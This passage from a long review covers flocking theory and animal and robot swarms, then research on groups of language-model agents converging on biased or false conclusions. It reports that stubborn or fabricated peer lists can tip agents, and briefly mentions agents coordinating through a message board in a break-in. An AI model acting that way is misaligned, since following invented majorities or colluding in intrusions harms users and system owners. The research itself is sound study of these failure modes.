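Step 3 removes much of the individual detail. If a pattern becomes ten times as wide, a term with two spatial derivatives shrinks by a factor of 100 and a term with four shrinks by a factor of 10,000, so the second matters less and less as patterns widen. Jentsch and Lee make a similar argument about memory. A fixed delay in the agents' responses becomes unimportant for changes that are slow enough, so agents that respond at once and agents that respond after half a second can obey equations of the same form.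 But a delay can still make pursuit look like alignment to someone tracking individuals.

### What the equations got right and wrong

Toner and Tu predicted that a flock on a flat surface can keep a common direction over any distance. This was surprising because a theorem rules it out for comparable systems in equilibrium, such as a flat sheet of tiny magnets that can point in any direction but stay where they are. Simulations of flocks support the prediction.

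The theory also predicts unusually large differences in density. Suppose a researcher counts the agents in patches that contain 100 on average, then in patches that contain 10,000. If the agents are scattered independently, the typical deviation from the average grows tenfold. Toner and Tu's original calculation implies that it grows about 40-fold in a flock on a flat surface. In Mahault and colleagues' simulations of the Vicsek model, it grew about 47-fold.

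Other predictions were less accurate. The theory uses three exponents to describe how a disturbance changes with its width $y$, measured across the flock's direction of travel. Typical deviations in heading scale as $y^{\chi}$, the disturbance's length along the direction of travel as $y^{\zeta}$, and its duration as $y^{z}$. Mahault and colleagues measured the exponents in simulations of millions to billions of agents. The table gives the values for flocks on a flat surface, along with a later calculation from *Dynamic Scaling of Two-Dimensional Polar Flocks* (Chaté and Solon, 2024).

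| Exponent | Toner and Tu, 1995 | Mahault and colleagues' simulations | Chaté and Solon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading, $\chi$ | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Length, $\zeta$ | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Duration, $z$ | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The value of $\chi$ is negative in every column, so deviations fade with distance and the flock stays ordered. The values of $\zeta$ give disturbances quite different shapes. According to the 1995 prediction, a disturbance 100 times as wide should be only 16 times as long, but in the simulations it was about 79 times as long.

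Earlier simulations seemed compatible with the 1995 values, perhaps because they were too small. Mahault and colleagues found that the behaviour changed at a scale of about 100 interaction radii, roughly the size of the systems others had studied. At the density they used, a square of that width contains 20,000 agents. The fish experiments described earlier used far fewer animals, so even a perfect large-scale theory might not predict how those fish behave.

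The calculation also left out several terms that matter at large scales, as Toner realised in 2012. Chaté and Solon's exponents agree much better with the simulations, but Chen, Jentsch and colleagues, in *The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025), dispute how Chaté and Solon obtained them. Chen's team, which includes Toner, argues that nobody can derive an exact relation between the exponents when the number of agents is fixed, and that the evidence for lasting order in such flocks comes from simulations rather than a mathematical argument.

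The two sides are closer on flocks whose members reproduce and die fast enough to keep the density nearly constant. For these, Chaté and Solon give exponents of −1/4, 3/4 and 5/4, and Chen and colleagues accept two of the three relations behind those numbers. *True and Quasi Long-Range Order in Malthusian Flocks* (2026) obtained the same values by a separate, approximate calculation. But Grosvenor and Patil studied a simplified version in *On the Renormalization Group Flow of Active Flocks* (2026) and could not find the third relation either. They warn that finite-size effects complicate the measured exponents, so there is reason for caution in using simulations to settle the argument.

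There is less evidence from real groups. In starling flocks of any size, birds' velocities are correlated across the whole flock. Suspensions of tiny rolling particles form flocks when driven by an electric field, and researchers can measure the properties of the waves that travel through them. *Self-organized vortex phases and hydrodynamic interactions in Bos taurus sperm cells* (2023) found that in flocks of bull sperm, the cells' orientations lost their correlation over shorter distances along the flock than across it, in qualitative agreement with the theory. According to Jentsch and Lee, however, no experiment on a living system has yet measured all the exponents needed to show which large-scale law the system obeys.

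### A general law may say little about individuals

The Toner–Tu equations apply to many systems because they leave out most of the differences between the rules that individuals follow. Jentsch and Lee use them for cells or robots crawling through a gel as well as for birds. *Thermodynamic constraints and exact scaling exponents of flocking matter* (Amoretti, 2024) treats it as a weakness that the model "lacks a clear microscopic derivation". Whether that is a weakness depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If starling flocks turned out to have exactly the predicted exponents, we would know why they resemble other flocks at large scales, but not whether each bird matches its neighbours' headings or chases them.

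If a swarm's exponents don't match the predicted ones, the mismatch could still show that an assumption about the individuals is wrong, although a match leaves many rules for individual behaviour possible. The equations assume a fixed number of agents, so birth and death change the large-scale law. The equations also assume that no direction is special, so they don't cover Lizárraga and de Aguiar's agents, each of which has its own preferred velocity.

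A biologist who wants to know the rule individuals follow has good reason to study each species separately. *Etroplus* mainly copy one fish at a time, while locusts seem to need at least two neighbours to keep a large group marching together. Barred flagtails match each other's headings, but mosquitofish show little sign of doing so. These animals have different senses and live in different conditions, and the physics of flocks doesn't imply that evolution gave them the same rule.

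Different swarming species may still share some features of individual behaviour. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* (Sridhar, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a model of how an animal chooses between targets in different directions. Like the ring attractor proposed for locusts, the model assumes that neurons representing different directions compete. An animal approaching two targets should first head between them, then abruptly choose one when the angle between them is large enough. With three targets, it should first rule out one and then choose between the other two.

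The researchers tested these predictions in virtual reality with fruit flies, desert locusts and young zebrafish. The insects approached stationary objects, while the fish followed virtual fish. The paths of all three species split as the model predicted, which is impressive given the differences between insects and fish and between their tasks.

The simpler rule considered for locusts also makes an animal choose abruptly between two targets, so the result for two targets is less decisive than it looks. If each target pulls with a strength of one divided by its distance, an animal's path between them becomes unstable when they are 90 degrees apart. If the pull falls with the square of the distance, this happens at 71 degrees. A researcher free to choose how the pull weakens with distance could therefore match a range of angles.

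A better test uses three targets in a row, with the animal starting directly in front of the middle one. Under either version of the simpler rule, the animal corrects small sideways errors and always walks to the middle target. A path that splits towards the outer targets counts against both versions, but Sridhar and colleagues' model predicts it.

The sequence of choices carries over between species. The angle at which an animal chooses depends on how its brain represents directions, so researchers may have to measure that angle separately for each species. The model doesn't imply that flies, locusts and fish use the same neural circuit, or that they respond to their companions in the same way in a crowd.

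### From simulated robots to real ones

Robots allow a stricter test of whether behaviour carries over, because the same controller can run under different conditions. A designer can develop a controller in simulation and then run it on real robots, whose sensors, motors and collisions never quite match the simulated ones. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap.

In the experiments described earlier, evolved networks lost the most performance when moved from simulation to real robots. At gathering, for example, EvoStick was the best of three methods in simulation but the worst on real robots. A high score in simulation was therefore a poor guide to which controller would do best in reality.

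A second simulation may be a better guide. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap in the automatic design of robot swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2020) took controllers designed in one simulation and tested them in another with different settings. The controllers performed worse in the second simulation, and the better of two design methods became the worse one. Others had seen both effects on real robots. A controller can therefore lose performance even without real hardware, if it relies on details of the simulation it was designed in.

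This supports a common explanation of the reality gap, that a flexible network can exploit quirks of the simulator that a controller made of fixed behaviours cannot. If that explanation is right, more flexible controllers should lose more performance in any new setting. But flexibility can't be the only factor, because the same design method, EvoStick, transferred better to a second type of robot.

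### Explanations of trained swarms

There is much less evidence for explanations of trained swarms. Mi and colleagues have tried the Agent Response Map on two tasks, filling a shape and escaping from predators. Their team includes all three researchers who first trained the flocking prey, so no independent group has yet tested the map or the claim that the prey use the Voronoi boundary as a target.

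Mi and colleagues report that prey still gathered at the boundary when the number of agents and their relative speeds changed. This supports the observation for other group sizes and settings within one simulation. It doesn't show that the prey aim for the boundary, since fleeing would also bring them there. Similarly, flocking emerged under two training algorithms, MADDPG and MAPPO, so it doesn't depend on one algorithm. But policies trained by different algorithms could produce flocking in different ways.

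Mi and colleagues also conclude more generally from the two tasks that agents learn the geometry of their surroundings and use it as a target. The geometry was the empty part of a shape in one task and a line between predators in the other. To count as a general explanation, this conclusion would have to predict which places will matter in a third task before anyone makes the map. Otherwise, agents gathering almost anywhere could count as support for it.

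A policy can transfer to new settings even if explanations of how it works do not. Zhou and colleagues flew the same policy on two kinds of drone, indoors and in woodland, without retraining it. The policy transferred partly because it receives distances divided by the swarm's intended spacing. A neighbour 0.75 metres away in a swarm with a spacing of 0.5 metres produces the same input as one 3 metres away in a swarm with a spacing of 2 metres.

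The flights show that the policy works in several places, but an explanation of how it works may hold in only some of them. The drones favoured their three nearest neighbours only in sparse groups, so a researcher who had studied only those groups might have concluded that the policy relies on three neighbours. That explanation would have been wrong for denser groups, even though the drones would still have flown well in them.

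An explanation can also hold for a new swarm when the policy it describes fails there. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a drone starts to turn when a neighbour is one second from colliding with it. The explanation then predicts that a heavier drone, which takes two seconds to turn, will crash. If the heavier drone starts to turn one second before the collision and crashes, the prediction was correct.

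### Testing an explanation in a new setting

The following procedure can show whether an explanation holds outside the group it came from:

1. Fix the rule and its settings using the original group. If a setting has to change, such as the speed of a new robot, measure it separately instead of adjusting it to fit the result.
2. Choose a rival explanation that also fits the original group, and a new setting in which the two should disagree.
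3. Write down both predictions before collecting any data, along with a baseline, such as what agents that ignore one another would do.
4. Check that the measure of group behaviour works in the new setting. As Jesus and Kuckling found, a measure suited to one comparison can fail in another.
5. Run the test and compare the size of the errors.

The two rules for agents going left or right, copying one other agent and switching when two others disagree, show how this works. Suppose a researcher has recorded only groups of 30. With the settings used earlier, copying gives a typical polarisation of 0.80 and the switching rule gives 0.77, which would be hard to tell apart in a short recording. The researcher then fixes both sets of settings and predicts the polarisation of a group of 400:

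| Explanation | Predicted polarisation, 400 agents | Error if the result is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one agent | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Switch if two disagree | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| No interaction | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A result of 0.40 would favour copying if repeated trials varied by much less than the gap between the predictions. It would also show why the baseline matters, because the rival explanation would be slightly less accurate than the baseline assumption that the agents ignore one another.

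A result of 0.60 would fit none of the three, but the agents might still be copying. Both predictions assume that an agent is equally likely to meet any other. This may be true of 30 agents but not of 400, since large groups can spread out, as Jhawar and colleagues' largest schools did. The researcher should therefore also record which agents are near each other, to tell whether a prediction failed because of the rule or because of the assumption about who meets whom.

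## Predicting groups of language-model agents from the responses of one

Researchers had to surround a locust with a band of virtual locusts to find out how it responds to its neighbours. The same experiment on a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model decides what to do, takes a few lines of text. An experimenter can tell the agent what the others have said, record its reply, and repeat this thousands of times. If an agent's behaviour depends only on the text it reads, those replies should be enough to predict what a whole group will do.

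### A bias that appears in the group

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of language-model agents can settle on a biased choice even when the agents show no bias individually. The agents play a naming game. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last few meetings. The instructions don't ask the agents to agree as a group, but the whole group can still end up using one word.

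*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended this work. Its agents choose between two words, gain 100 points for a match, lose 50 for a mismatch, and remember up to five meetings. The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, running 1,000 games with 24 agents for each combination. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one that single agents lacked. Single agents' tendency between "her" and "his" was nearly the same in all four models, but groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

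The single-agent test covers only an agent's first choice, when its memory is empty, so it can miss a bias in how the agent responds to a match or mismatch. Suppose each agent first picks either word with equal probability, repeats a word that has just matched, and picks "her" with probability 0.6 after a mismatch. In the first round, a quarter of the agents match on "her", a quarter match on "his", and half are in mismatched pairs. In the next round, "her" gets 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 55 per cent of the choices.

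Flint and colleagues could write the whole rule out as a table. A remembered meeting has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five meetings has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. For each one, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word, and then simulated groups from the table without calling the model again. They also derived an equation for very large groups:

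$$\frac{ds_k}{dt}=\sum_{i,j} q_{ij\to k}\,s_i\,s_j-s_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the share of agents in memory state $k$, and $q_{ij\to k}$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. The sum counts agents arriving in state $k$ and the last term counts agents leaving it.

In small groups, a word that happens to do well in the first few meetings can become the one everyone uses. In larger groups these chance effects average out, and above some size every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size was only two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". According to the equation, agreement on the other word is often stable too. A large group would stay with that word if it started close enough to agreement on it, but groups that start with empty memories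 aren't close enough.

### Conformity against preference

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a group of agents without memory does begin with most of its members on the less favoured side. At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and the opinion each supports, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The program shuffles the list, gives the agents random names, and doesn't tell the agent what it chose last time. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", and a few were harmless, such as "coffee" and "tea".

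Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}.$$

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. $\beta$ measures conformity. When it is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when it is high, the agent nearly always joins the majority. $h$ measures bias, with positive values favouring the first opinion. If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time when the others are evenly divided, but only 23 per cent of the time when three-quarters of them support the second.

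A prediction for a large group follows in three steps:

1. Once every agent has chosen again in response to $m$, a share $P(m)$ supports the first opinion and $1-P(m)$ the second.
2. The difference between these shares is $2P(m)-1$, which equals $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$.
3. The group stops changing when this new difference equals the old one, so that $m=\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$.

With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, the equation has three solutions. At $m=0.98$, 99 per cent of the agents support the opinion they favour, and at $m=-0.87$, 94 per cent support the other one. The third solution, $m=-0.43$, is the dividing line between them. If more than about 72 per cent of the agents start with the less favoured opinion, the group moves to 94 per cent support for that opinion and stays there. In a finite group, chance could eventually shift the group to the favoured opinion, but this may take a very long time.

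As the bias grows, the dividing line and the solution at −0.87 approach each other, then merge and disappear, leaving only agreement on the favoured opinion. They merge when the curve on the right of the equation just touches the straight line on the left. Both then have a slope of 1, so $\beta(1-m^2)=1$ and $m=-\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$. Substituting this into the equation gives the limit on the size of the bias:

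$$|h_c|=\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta},$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A majority against the bias can persist only if $\beta$ is above 1 and $|h|$ is below this limit.

The limit is 0.27 when $\beta$ is 2 and 0.05 when $\beta$ is 1.2. When the others are evenly divided, an agent picks its favoured opinion 74 per cent of the time at the first limit and 53 per cent of the time at the second. Strongly conforming agents can therefore get stuck on an opinion that each of them would otherwise reject about three times out of four, while even a slight preference prevents this among weakly conforming agents.

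More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside the limit for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To test the limit, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95 per cent of the agents on the less favoured side. The limit correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups returned to the favoured side.

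Groups of 50 Gemma agents that began evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 70 per cent began with biological sex classification, some runs settled on one opinion and some on the other, and when 90 per cent did, almost all settled on biological sex classification. Gemma groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" settled on renewable energy from every starting split.

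This prediction relies on the mean-field approximation, which is safer here than with fish because the prompt shows each agent the whole group. It is more surprising that one curve with two adjustable numbers fits so many models and topics.

De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for any group that ends up with the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even split, even on a harmless question such as whether coffee is better than tea. They estimate the bias from agents shown a list of other agents' opinions, and the same model might answer differently without the list.

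### Tipping the group

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to see how many it takes to move a group. If there are $z$ stubborn agents for every ordinary one, all supporting the same side $s$ (+1 or −1), an ordinary agent sees an average of

$$M=\frac{m+zs}{1+z},$$

and the equation for the group becomes $m=\tanh[\beta(M+h)]$. With $\beta$ at 2 and $h$ at 0.2, it takes 20 stubborn agents to turn 50 ordinary ones against their bias. The group then stays there after the stubborn agents leave. Turning it back takes only three, because the bias now helps.

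In the experiments, 35 stubborn agents permanently moved 50 Gemma agents to the opinion "biological sex classification". On renewable energy, however, the group returned to its original opinion after the researchers withdrew 225 stubborn agents. For some opinion pairs, a stubborn minority of under 10 per cent was enough to tip a group of 50 or more.

To compare predicted and observed tipping points, De Marzo and colleagues gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The observed values cluster around the predicted ones in their plot, but the paper reports no average error. The researchers let the group adjust for only 50 steps at each level, or about one choice per agent. Groups change slowly near a tipping point, so some may have needed longer to tip.

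An agent responds to the list in its prompt, whether or not it is accurate. A few very active accounts could therefore look like a majority, and someone could influence a single agent by listing peers that don't exist.

### Why group size gives conflicting results

Three of the same researchers, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), had earlier studied neutral choices, such as "Opinion A" and "Opinion B", in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, so they needed only $\beta$ and no bias. They found that a group can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if $\beta$ is above about $(\ln N)/2$, where $N$ is the number of agents. This is because even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 2, this probability is 0.018, or about one dissenter at a time in a group of 50 and about nine in a group of 500.

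Most models in that study conformed less as the group grew, which makes agreement in large groups even harder. The largest group that could coordinate was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A group of 150 Llama agents that split whenever its members disagreed kept dividing into smaller groups until the remaining ones stayed together.

The 2026 paper found that conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. Higher conformity and a weaker bias would both make a large group more likely to get stuck on the option it is biased against.

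*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, repeated the earlier measurement with the same prompt and six models, most of them newer. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Choice | Models | Conformity as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, 2025 | Neutral options | GPT, Claude and Llama models | Falls for most models |
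| De Marzo and colleagues, 2026 | Three pairs of political opinions | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 mini | Stays level or rises slightly |
| Itkin, 2026 | Neutral options, prompt from the 2025 paper | GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B | Falls |
| Itkin, 2026 | Neutral options, prompt from the 2025 paper | DeepSeek-chat, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | Stays level |

The choice of model matters, since Itkin found both trends with the same prompt. The two papers by De Marzo and colleagues differ in both models and topics, so comparing them can't show whether the topic also matters. The prompt's wording seems to affect the trend less, but it can change a prediction. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt in 2026, the curve kept its shape, but $\beta$ and $h$ shifted enough that some opinion pairs could fall inside the limit with one version and outside it with another.

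Itkin attributes the falling trend to some models' difficulty in detecting a slight majority in a long list. When he added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, its conformity no longer fell as the list grew. But when he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers didn't get worse with longer lists. He takes this second result as support for his account, although it suggests that the model can find the majority in a long list but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own choice. The 2025 paper supports the same interpretation, as it reports no major change in results on simple counting tasks as lists grew.

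Itkin also reports that agents always followed a majority of 75 per cent, however long the list. But once $\beta$ has fallen to 1, the tanh curve predicts that an agent would join such a majority only 73 per cent of the time. A single value of $\beta$ may therefore not describe these models in large groups. A group that can't reach agreement from an even split might still reach it if it started with a clear majority.

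In the naming game, an agent meets one other at a time and its prompt doesn't grow with the group, so its rule stays the same. Larger groups behave differently only because chance matters less, as in schools of copying fish. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, a larger group also means a longer prompt, which can change the rule. A researcher who wants to predict a group of 1,000 from tests on one agent therefore has to know whether the prompt grows with the group. If it does, the test prompts need to list the other 999 agents.

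### When a simple stand-in is enough

Itkin's main proposal is to replace each language model in a simulated society with a formula that has two to twelve adjustable numbers. He fits the formula to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions, then simulates the society on a laptop. Whether this simulation reproduces the original society's behaviour depends mainly on what each agent perceives.

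Suppose agents respond in proportion to a figure for inflation, which they misread by about one percentage point.

- If every agent misreads it independently, the errors mostly cancel. The average error is about 0.03 points among 1,000 agents and 0.003 among 100,000.
- If the agents belong to ten communities and everyone in a community misreads the figure in the same way, only ten independent errors are left to cancel. The average error stays at about 0.3 points however many agents there are.
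- If agents respond only to their own neighbours, the result depends on who is connected to whom, and a single average can't represent that.

In the second case the stand-in needs a separate average for each community, and in the third it needs to track pairs of connected agents. If agents respond to past events, the stand-in also needs to keep track of those events. When Itkin gave DeepSeek's model a history of exchanges, the earlier exchanges together influenced its attitude about half as much as the latest one. Most of that influence came from the last few of the earlier exchanges, so a short memory may be enough.

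The shape of the response also matters because, as in the cockroach example, the average of a curved response differs from the response to the average. Itkin tested five predictions on each of two responses fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. All five held for how much a simulated household spent, where the response was nearly straight, but two failed for whether the household worked, where the response was strongly curved. The error for the work decision fell to 0.018 and stayed there from 100 agents to 3,200. He calculated afterwards that the curvature alone would produce an error of that size.

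Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, shows why the third case is difficult. In the original simulation, news of a Valentine's party reached 13 residents. In Itkin's stand-in for that simulation, it reached 11.4 residents on average when each knew about six others, about 7 when each knew four, and about 19 when each knew ten. When every informed resident could talk to everyone, it reached all 25. Itkin didn't have the town's real network, so the close match at six acquaintances depends on a plausible guess about how many people each resident knew.

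Itkin also checks whether a result is evidence about behaviour before trying to reproduce it. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its creators reported that it reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin tosses and got −0.998. The simulation calculates output almost entirely from the number of people working, so the correlation comes from the accounting rather than from the language models' decisions.

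EconAgent's other well-known result, a negative relationship between unemployment and inflation, does depend on how the households behave. In Itkin's version with DeepSeek, the correlation was −0.73 when he asked the model to reason before deciding and −0.43 when he didn't. Other models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with a reasoning prompt, and the published value is −0.619, so he concludes that the exact number depends on the model and prompt.

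The rule is useful because it helps researchers decide what kind of stand-in to build before running a large simulation. The evidence for it is still limited. Itkin mostly used DeepSeek's models instead of the ones in the original simulations. He recorded his predictions beforehand but saved them to his repository together with the results, and he acknowledges that outsiders therefore can't confirm the predictions came first.

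### A prediction that failed

The studies so far involve opinions or conventions, for which there is no correct answer. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) tried to predict whether groups would get the facts right. 32 agents judge whether a claim about the climate is true. In each of eight rounds, they write two-sentence messages supporting their current answer, read messages from some of the others, and answer again. The experimenter controls how many messages they read.

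Fukushima first asked a single agent running on Llama 3.1 8B 31,824 questions with different sets of messages. If $l$ of $k$ messages supported the correct answer, the probability that the agent chose it was close to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},\qquad u=c+a_k\,l-b_k\,(k-l).$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as before in a different notation. Here $c$ is the agent's leaning before it reads any messages, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights of a correct and an incorrect message. Each message counts for less when there are more of them. The weights fell from 2.11 and 1.53 with a single message to 0.23 and 0.39 with twelve.

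Before running any groups, Fukushima used these measurements to predict that agents would reach the correct answer from any starting point if they read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. Reading fewer messages should help because it reduces a wrong majority's influence on each agent.

The prediction failed. Across 1,414 runs, the correct side won fewer than half the runs under every condition. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the correct answer, it won only 28 to 45 per cent of runs.

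The main cause was a difference in starting values. The starting value averaged 0.94 for the claims used to measure the agent, so an agent with no messages chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time. For the four claims used in the group experiment, it was between 0.16 and 0.55. An agent that reads twelve messages, six on each side, chooses correctly about half the time with a starting value of 0.94, but only 34 per cent of the time with 0.3. A group of agents with the lower value drifts towards the wrong answer.

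When Fukushima used each claim's own starting value and kept the message weights unchanged, the rule reproduced the results, with a typical error of 0.09 in the final share of correct agents. He made this calculation after seeing the failure, so it explains the result but isn't a successful prediction.

The discussions were also too short. The limit of 6.4 messages applies to a discussion that goes on indefinitely, and groups near the limit need more than eight rounds to settle, so the test would have been unreliable there even with the right starting values. The short discussions can't explain the runs in which agents read the fewest messages. In those runs, an eight-round simulation of the original rule predicted that groups starting with few correct agents would end up wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time, but they ended up wrong 75 per cent of the time.

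The starting value depended on a tendency to affirm whatever the claim asserted. All four claims were false, so the correct answer was to deny them. When Fukushima rewrote each one to assert the opposite, making it true, the groups switched to the correct answer, with 98 to 100 per cent of agents choosing it. On three other claims that were already true, groups moved towards the correct answer even when only an eighth of the agents started with it.

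Groups running on a second model, Qwen3 8B, didn't follow the wording in this way. For eight claims and two limits on reading, Fukushima used single-agent data to predict whether a group would always reach one answer or whether the outcome would depend on how many agents began with the correct one. He was right in 15 of 16 conditions. Where the starting share mattered, the predicted tipping point differed from the observed one by 0.04 on average. He had fixed the method for choosing the claims in advance, but he recalculated the predictions afterwards with a revised procedure. The results are therefore good evidence that single-agent responses contain the information needed to predict group outcomes, but somewhat weaker evidence that anyone could have used them to forecast these outcomes.

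The message weights carried over from one set of claims to another, but the starting values didn't. The bias $h$ in De Marzo and colleagues' model also varies with the topic and the prompt. Measurements of a model's conformity and bias in one discussion may therefore not hold in another, and a researcher needs to measure at least the bias again on the question the group will discuss.

### From single experiments to a method

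Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose making this kind of work a general method for AI safety. They use the term "agentic microphysics" for the study of local interactions in which one agent's output becomes another's input. They adopt Epstein's standard for explanation and set three conditions for a good account:

- Descriptive adequacy: the proposed rules generate the pattern.
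- Explanatory adequacy: the account identifies the process that produces the pattern, without building the result into the assumptions.
- Observational adequacy: evidence from real systems supports that process.

The work itself has five stages:

1. Choose a risk, such as collusion or a cascade of false information.
2. State the local rules and conditions that might produce it.
3. Build a simulated group with those rules and see whether the risk appears.
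4. Test changes that might prevent it, either to the model or to how the agents interact.
5. Compare the results with data from deployed systems.

Language-model agents differ most from animals at the fourth stage. A designer can decide which messages an agent sees, in what order, and how much of the past it keeps, whereas nobody can change how many neighbours a starling attends to.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They varied the number of likes on each item and its position in the feed to find out which one makes agents converge on the same items. To reduce this convergence, a designer could shuffle the feed separately for each agent if agents mostly follow position, or hide the likes if they mostly follow likes.

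De Marzo and colleagues make a strong case that they meet the first two of these conditions. Their rule generates groups that stay stuck, and they measured it from individual choices without fitting it to the outcome. They don't meet the third, because they offer no evidence that any deployed group of agents has become stuck in this way. Fukushima's work doesn't offer this evidence either.

### How far these agents are from deployed ones

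A sceptic could object that the fitted rules describe a very artificial task. De Marzo and colleagues' agents choose between two phrases, give no reasons and remember nothing, not even their own last answer. They get almost no information except the list of opinions, so it isn't surprising that they follow it. An agent working on software or a budget has tools, a role and a long record of what it has done, and can usually do more than pick one of two answers.

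Flint and colleagues' agents had memories, and a table of their responses was still enough to predict the group. But such a table grows quickly with the number of words the agents can choose from. With five remembered meetings, it has 1,365 entries for two words and about ten billion for ten words, because each meeting then has 100 possible outcomes. Agents that write freely have no list of possible states, so researchers have to find a short summary of what an agent has read that still predicts its reply.

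Fukushima's results suggest that such a summary sometimes exists. His agents wrote and read real messages, yet the number of agents on each side predicted most of their behaviour. In 11 of the 12 conditions that began with a large correct majority, the final share of correct agents was 0.05 to 0.17 higher than the rule predicted. He suggests that the messages may have become more persuasive over the rounds, which a simple count would not capture.

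Incentives and networks are harder to leave out of such predictions. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbours' choices, and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent was assigned a favourite colour and earned £0.20 if the group agreed on that colour, £0.15 if the group agreed on the other, and nothing if the group didn't agree. The agents had a log of the last ten rounds and, in some versions, could send messages.

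Groups running on six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games. Those running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180, partly because its agents gave up their own colour more readily when most of their neighbours chose the other. But even the GPT-5.6 Sol groups never agreed when the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four and the agents couldn't send messages.

A conformity curve measured when each agent can see the whole group would not predict that failure. In a tight cluster, an agent can see three neighbours who all agree with it while most of the network has chosen the other colour. Strong conformity could then make agreement across the network harder, because each cluster would keep its own choice. This is Itkin's third case, in which predicting the group's behaviour requires knowing the network as well as the individual response. All 36 agents also chose at once instead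 of in turn, which can change the outcome.

The objection therefore applies more to the existing numbers than to the method. The 60 per cent figure for Gemma applies to one prompt format and 100 pairs of phrases, and it is not the chance that a working group of agents will go wrong. It is also weak evidence about agents that plan together, like those that coordinated through a message board during the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

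Logs from deployed systems would allow a closer test. A researcher could take the full text an agent had read before a decision, reverse the position taken in one colleague's message, and ask the same model to decide again several hundred times. Repeating this with two, three and more messages reversed would give a response curve for a real task, with the agent's tools, role and history unchanged. If the curve predicted how often real groups of such agents agreed on a wrong decision, it would provide the evidence from deployed systems that these studies lack.

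## What the methods offer for explaining the inside of AI models

A conformity curve predicts how often a language-model agent will join a majority, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a list of opinions to an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by explaining a network's behaviour in terms of what its parts compute, as biologists explain the marching of a locust band in terms of what each locust does.

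Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with a copy of a network already has, in one sense, a complete explanation of it. They can follow every multiplication using its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output for any input. But this doesn't help anyone understand the network, so researchers look for a simpler algorithm that people can understand and that is still faithful to what happens inside. SHAP scores and Agent Response Maps don't provide such an algorithm, because they relate a network's inputs to its outputs without describing the steps between.

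### Tokens as interacting particles

The closest link to swarm research is shared mathematics. Large language models use a type of network called a transformer, which divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adjusts every token's vector using a weighted average over the tokens, so "bank" gets one vector after "river" and another after "savings".

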